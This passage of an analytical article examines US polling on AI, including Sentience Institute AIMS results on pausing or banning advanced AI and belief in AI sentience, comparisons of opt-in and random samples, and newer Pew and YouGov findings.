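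Anthis and colleagues report that a "reversed version" of the question drew 65.9% support, which means support for the pause, not for its critics. According to the full wording in the appendix by Pauketat and colleagues, respondents read that critics of the letter believed AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits", then answered the same question about whether they supported or opposed a pause. Support was only about 3 points lower than after reading the argument in favor. If the same people answered both versions, as the reporting suggests, some may have repeated their earlier answer to be consistent.

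Other wordings produced lower support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with the effective altruism movement, polled 2,444 adults in April 2023. It told them that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and let them choose a neutral answer. It found 51% in favor, 25% against and 20% neutral. It also cites a YouGov poll that framed the question in three ways, with support ranging from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%. Depending on the question, between half and 70% of adults therefore supported a pause in spring 2023, at least twice as many as opposed it each time.

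Views on extinction varied much more. In the supplement, 51.5% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 9% thought this was at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war, and 72% said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life.

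These results are technically consistent with the finding that 47.9% agreed AI is "likely to cause human extinction", since that statement had no time limit. But they suggest that most of those people either didn't expect a catastrophe in their lifetimes or hadn't thought about when it might happen.

### The precedent of the slaughterhouse ban

The Sentience Institute had found surprising support for a sweeping ban before. In 2017, 43% of Americans surveyed, or 47% of those with an opinion, agreed with banning slaughterhouses, although few Americans are vegetarian. In the same survey, 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice. Other researchers got a similar figure when they repeated the question about a ban, but 27% of the supporters in their survey said they hadn't been aware that it would leave them unable to eat meat. Without those people, support fell to 34%.

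Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a more demanding test from 2022, in which respondents read a definition of slaughterhouses and short arguments for and against a ban. In a sample of 700, support for a ban was 20.4% among those who only answered the question and 7.9% among those who also had to explain their reasons. A second survey asked all 2,698 respondents for reasons and found 15.7% support. The first survey's margins of error were wide, so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. The overall fall from 43% is too large to be due to chance, although the samples differed as well as the questions.

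In *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, Britton and Norwood (2022) added "and will stop eating meat" to the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" for about half their respondents. According to a Rethink Priorities researcher's rough tally of their data, 26% agreed with the shorter statement, but only 18% agreed with the longer one.

Anthis defended the simpler wording in the forum comments on *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. He argued that every wording influences the answer and none is objectively correct, and that simple statements are closest to what readers imagine when they see a poll result. He also pointed out that a different question with arguments on both sides had produced much more support for ending animal farming, and that 48% of voters in Sioux Falls had backed a ban on new slaughterhouses in the city. Rethink Priorities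 had already addressed the Sioux Falls vote, saying that the campaigners objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby, not to slaughter.

Anthis is right that no wording is neutral, but a figure that can fall from 43% to 16% is a poor guide to how a real campaign would go, because opponents would make their case. In 2017 he suggested that animal advocates might succeed with stronger proposals than they were using, and the institute draws much the same lesson for AI safety advocates in its policy post on AIMS.

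The analogy is limited because a slaughterhouse ban would take away meat, which most Americans eat, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would not have taken away anything they had in 2023. The pause also kept most of its support when respondents read a counterargument. But the researchers gave no counterargument for any of the five bans, so the 63% to 72% support for them is less secure than the support for a pause.

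### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the supplement to study who wants AI regulated. They averaged three statements into a score for slowing AI down, including the reversed one on regulation, and three into a score for bans (on smarter-than-human AI, large data centers and AI sentience). For each score they fitted an equation of the form

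support = b₁ × trust in government + b₂ × trust in companies + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + controls + error.

The controls include age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. The method, seemingly unrelated regressions, estimates both equations together and allows their errors to be correlated, since someone unusually keen on bans is probably keen on slowdowns too. Both equations contain the same predictors, so separate regressions would give the same coefficients, but estimating the equations together lets the researchers compare them properly.

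The coefficients below are standardized. Each is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor, holding the other predictors constant.

| Predictor | Slowdown, trust only | Bans, trust only | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
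| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. On the original seven-point scales, a person who sees about 1.6 points more risk than an otherwise similar person would be about 1 point more supportive of bans. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6 to 8% of the variance by themselves.

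Bullock and colleagues' index of government trust had almost no simple correlation with support for slowdowns (−0.05) or bans (−0.01), although they write in their abstract that people with higher trust in government favor regulation. Two of the index's three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them. The one question that directly measures trust correlated negatively with support for both slowdowns (−0.28) and bans (−0.20).

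The positive coefficients appear only after the researchers control for trust in companies and AI. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and this broader trust is associated with less support for regulation. Among people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI, those who trust government more are somewhat more supportive of regulation. When the single trust question replaces the index, the coefficients fall to 0.08 or 0.09.

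Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect. Fear may lead people to want bans, but people who already dislike AI may agree both that it is dangerous and that governments should stop it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also inflate the link, since agreeing always meant seeing more risk or supporting a ban. It can't explain all the results, because people who agreed that they trust AI were less likely to agree with the bans.

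### Does fear of AI reduce concern for it?

Pauketat and colleagues found that attitudes in the supplement formed two clusters, one fearful of AI and one sympathetic to it. People who saw more existential risk also tended to feel more threatened and to favor more caution. They tended to attribute less mind to language models, feel less positive about AI, trust it less, and care less about how people treat it. People with more sympathetic and less fearful attitudes tended to be more supportive of a bill of rights for sentient AIs.

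Based on this, the researchers suggest there may be a trade-off, because publicity about the dangers of AI might make people care less about AIs that could suffer. If so, two of the institute's aims, AI safety and a wider moral circle, would partly conflict.

Acquiescence probably doesn't create this pattern and may make it look weaker than it is. Someone who agrees with everything would score high on both fear and concern, which would raise the correlation, but it was still negative.

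But the correlation could arise without fear reducing concern. Seeing a friendly mind in a chatbot might make people less afraid of it. Or both clusters might reflect a general liking or dislike of AI, which seems plausible because trust and positive emotions go together so closely with moral concern. Age could contribute too, since older adults attributed less mind to AI and were more supportive of slowing it down.

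The evidence over time is also mixed. Pauketat and colleagues write that more caution went with less moral consideration in every wave, but in 2021 the caution index did not correlate with moral consideration. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to feel more threatened by AI, while their moral concern for particular kinds of AI held steady or rose. Individuals who feel more threatened could still show less concern, but concern did not obviously fall across the population as fear rose.

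An experiment could test whether fear of AI lowers sympathy for it by showing randomly chosen people a warning about AI risk and then measuring their concern for sentient AIs. The two 2023 questionnaires slightly resemble this experiment, because one focused on danger and the other on moral treatment. But the researchers also removed the word "sentient" from the danger questionnaire, so nobody can tell how much of the lower sympathy came from fear and how much from the missing word.

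## The 2024 wave and how opinion stands since

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute gave the main AIMS questionnaire to two groups of US adults. Ipsos recruited 1,099 people from the usual panels. Another 1,510 came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, many of them academic. Much of the research on how people perceive AI minds relies on Prolific, partly because it is cheaper and faster. Pauketat and colleagues reported the comparison between the two groups in February 2026.

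The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. With samples this large, a gap of about 4 points can be significant, so many of the differences could be small.

| Belief or policy | Usual sample (Ipsos) | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
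| Support a ban on developing AI sentience | 66% | 57% |

Prolific respondents were less likely to believe that AI is already sentient, but more likely to think it could be one day. They were also much more willing to give a definite answer about current systems.

The Prolific sample scored lower on all six indices that Pauketat and colleagues compared, including moral concern and perceived threat. This is a little odd because, in the 2023 supplement, people who felt more threatened by AI tended to show less moral concern for it, so a less threatened sample might be expected to show more. People on the usual panels may be more inclined to agree with statements and give high ratings, which would raise both scores and could explain the result.

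### Who was in each sample

Prolific's "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but not for education or income. The figures below describe the samples before weighting.

| Trait | Usual sample (Ipsos) | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 8% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
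| Average politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Have had a conversation with an AI | 29% | 64% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| None of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |

Prolific respondents also reported much lower incomes. Only 6% were in the top bracket ($100,000 or more), compared with between 39% and 47% in the published figures for the census and the Ipsos sample.

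### How much of the gap these traits explain

An obvious guess is that Prolific respondents think differently about AI because they are more educated, more liberal and more used to it. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study pay gaps. It estimates how much of a gap between two groups would remain if they had the same traits. Regressions first estimate how strongly each trait goes with an attitude, and the gap then splits into two parts:

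gap = (difference in average traits × association of those traits with the attitude) + remainder.

Prolific respondents scored about 0.4 points higher on exposure to AI than the usual sample. Judging by the published results, each extra point of exposure goes with about 0.09 points more moral concern, so exposure alone would make the Prolific sample about 0.04 points more concerned. It was actually 0.43 points less concerned, so the difference in exposure makes the gap harder to explain.

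Adding up all the traits gives the following results, converted here from percentages of the gap into points on each scale. A negative number means the traits predicted a higher score for Prolific.

| Index | Ipsos average | Prolific average | Gap | Predicted from traits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Moral Concern | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Mind Perception | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −2.21 | 7.20 |
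| AS Treatment | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| AS Caution | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Pro-AS Activism | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Perceived Threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

The measured traits accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern between the Prolific and Ipsos respondents. If the Prolific respondents had matched the Ipsos respondents in age, income, politics, AI use and the other traits in the model, they would still have shown less concern, and the gap would have been almost as wide. On four of the other indices, matching the samples would have widened the gap.

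The unexplained part may come partly from differences between the samples that nobody measured, such as how carefully people read the questions. The same trait may also be linked to different attitudes in each sample. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be difficult to make Prolific data approximate the usual sample by adjusting for demographics.

Their result also raises a doubt about the usual Ipsos sample. Raking corrects that sample for six census traits, but people with similar traits gave noticeably different answers depending on which panel they had joined. Adjusting for traits doesn't make Prolific match Ipsos, so it may not make Ipsos match the country either.

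### Is the usual sample closer to the truth?

Both samples are opt-in, though Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample "nationally representative" and treat it as the standard. In a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Langer (2026) quoted the association's guidance that pollsters should avoid claims of "representativeness" for such samples, and that reporting a margin of sampling error for them is misleading.

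Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel by drawing home addresses at random, provides a useful outside check on the two samples. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew's earlier finding that 33% of adults had used an AI chatbot by August 2024. A few months later, 29% of the Ipsos sample and 64% of the Prolific sample said they had had a conversation with an AI. The questions weren't identical, but the Ipsos figure is so much closer to Pew's that the usual Ipsos sample almost certainly better reflects how familiar Americans were with AI.

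It could still give a worse picture of what they believed. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a study of 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas tended to resemble the population better, in attitudes as well as demographics, but often gave less valid answers. The researchers measured validity by attentiveness, effort and honesty, among other things. A summary of the study places Prolific in the top group for validity. The Ipsos panels were not among the nine, so the study can't show which AIMS sample's respondents answered more carefully.

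Asking a random sample the same questions would be the best test, although random samples have problems too. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer ensures accuracy. They work for a survey firm that sells both random and non-random samples. Pew's response rate, counting everyone lost between the first invitation and the final questionnaire, was 3% in February 2026.

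Even so, random samples were clearly more accurate when Pew compared three of them with three opt-in samples in 2021, using 28 facts with known answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the average error was 5.8 points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for random ones. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points on the questions Pew could check by age.

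### False answers and rare beliefs

Pew attributes much of this error to "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect rewards and often answer yes to whatever they are asked. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, looked for them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults in November 2024, the month the AIMS wave began. The survey included four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network Pew had made up. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four.

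These answers distort estimates of rare beliefs the most, especially among young adults. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of a random sample agreed with the same statement. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Many of these respondents may not be young, since claiming to be young can help someone qualify for a survey.

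Belief that AI is already sentient is uncommon enough to be vulnerable. Suppose that 10% of the usual 2024 sample were bogus and that 60% of them answered yes. If *t* is the share of sincere respondents who believed it, then

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × t = 0.17,

which gives *t* ≈ 0.12. Careless answers at that rate would account for most of the difference between 17% and Prolific's 11%. They would matter less for the ban on AI sentience. Even if every bogus respondent supported it, support among the rest would be

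(0.66 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 62%.

The 10% and 60% are invented. Pew used a different supplier and set no quotas, and AIMS had an attention check, so AIMS's share of bogus respondents may have been lower. But Mercer warns that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and that honest respondents can fail them.

Some of the AIMS data doesn't fit this explanation well. On Prolific, 32% said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, compared with 15% of the usual sample. Both figures seem too high, but if the usual sample had more people carelessly answering yes, its figure should have been the higher one. However, these answers seem to come from a checklist, which careless respondents can finish fastest by ticking very few boxes. Prolific respondents were also more interested in AI.

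In late 2024, the share of Americans who believed that some AI was already sentient seems to have been roughly 11% to 17%, though the true figure may have been lower. Age comparisons, including the 2023 finding that younger adults attributed more mind to AI, need more caution.

### Three waves compared

The two best-known AIMS questions now have results from three waves of the usual sample. The 2024 figures for belief in existing sentience are unweighted, but that sample needed little weighting.

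| Question | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18.1% | 18.8% | 17% | 11% |
| Support a ban on developing AI sentience | 57.7% | 61.5% | 66% | 57% |
| Respondents | 1,232 | 1,169 | 1,099 | 1,510 |

Belief that some AI is already sentient hardly changed over three years, even though the share of the usual sample who had talked with an AI rose from 16% to 29%. Whatever bias the panels have, these results show no sign that using chatbots persuaded many more people that AI can feel.

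Support for the ban rose by about 8 points. That is roughly 3.5 times its standard error if about 15% of the 2024 sample had no opinion, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

Pew's work gives little sign of growth in the number of bogus respondents, which could also have pushed support up. In its 2021 opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. In November 2024, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15. The panels and questions differed, so this is only a rough check.

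A change of panel can hide a trend, as the Prolific column shows. If the institute had switched from Ipsos to Prolific in 2024, support for the ban would have appeared to fall from 61.5% to 57%, but in the Ipsos sample it rose to 66%.

The institute ran another wave of AIMS and a supplement in 2025, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026). No results from either appear to be public as of early December 2026. The 2024 results took more than a year to come out, so this delay isn't unusual.

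### The pace of AI in newer polls

More recent polls by other organizations suggest that Americans have become more wary of AI. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults from its random-sample panel whether they thought AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The AIMS supplement asked an opt-in sample a similar question in 2023.

| Pace of AI | AIMS supplement, 2023 | Pew, February 2026 |
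|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 48.9% | 63% |
| Fine, or about right | 30.0% | 19% |
| Too slow | 2.5% | 2% |
| Not sure | 18.6% | 16% |

The 14-point difference at the top is large, but changes in wording and sample type could account for some of it. Questions that the same pollster has repeated are better evidence of a trend. Semafor reports a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 said so. Gottfried and colleagues also found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, although they use it more.

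The public's low trust in government has also persisted. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a national sample of adults a different question about the pace of AI, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. Someone could say that and still be happy with the speed, so the result doesn't measure support for slowing down.

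Pew also asked people what kind of AI first comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. AIMS still asks about "robots/AIs". If more people now picture a chatbot when they read that phrase, that may explain some of the changes between waves.

### Consciousness and superintelligence

There is much less recent polling on whether AI has feelings. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the 2023 pause letter, tested what Americans knew about current AI and found that many recognized it cannot experience genuine emotions. "AI has emotions" counted as a factual error in that poll, whereas AIMS treats belief in AI sentience as an opinion and lets people answer that they aren't sure. The results are broadly compatible, since far more AIMS respondents rejected the idea that AI is already sentient than accepted it.

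A more recent Economist/YouGov poll asked about a different mental ability. It surveyed 1,604 adult citizens in late May 2026, also from an opt-in panel. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions. A person could doubt that AI can make moral judgments and still think it can suffer, as many people do about animals.

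In September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The closest AIMS result is from 2023, when a majority of respondents supported banning AI smarter than humans. Pew's published questions from February 2026 don't cover a ban, so they can't show whether a random sample would also support one.

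The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey did cover "superhuman" AI. Majorities said its benefits were good reasons to develop it, and majorities also said its risks were good reasons not to. People who accept both sets of reasons might support or oppose a ban depending on which reasons a pollster or campaign brings to mind.
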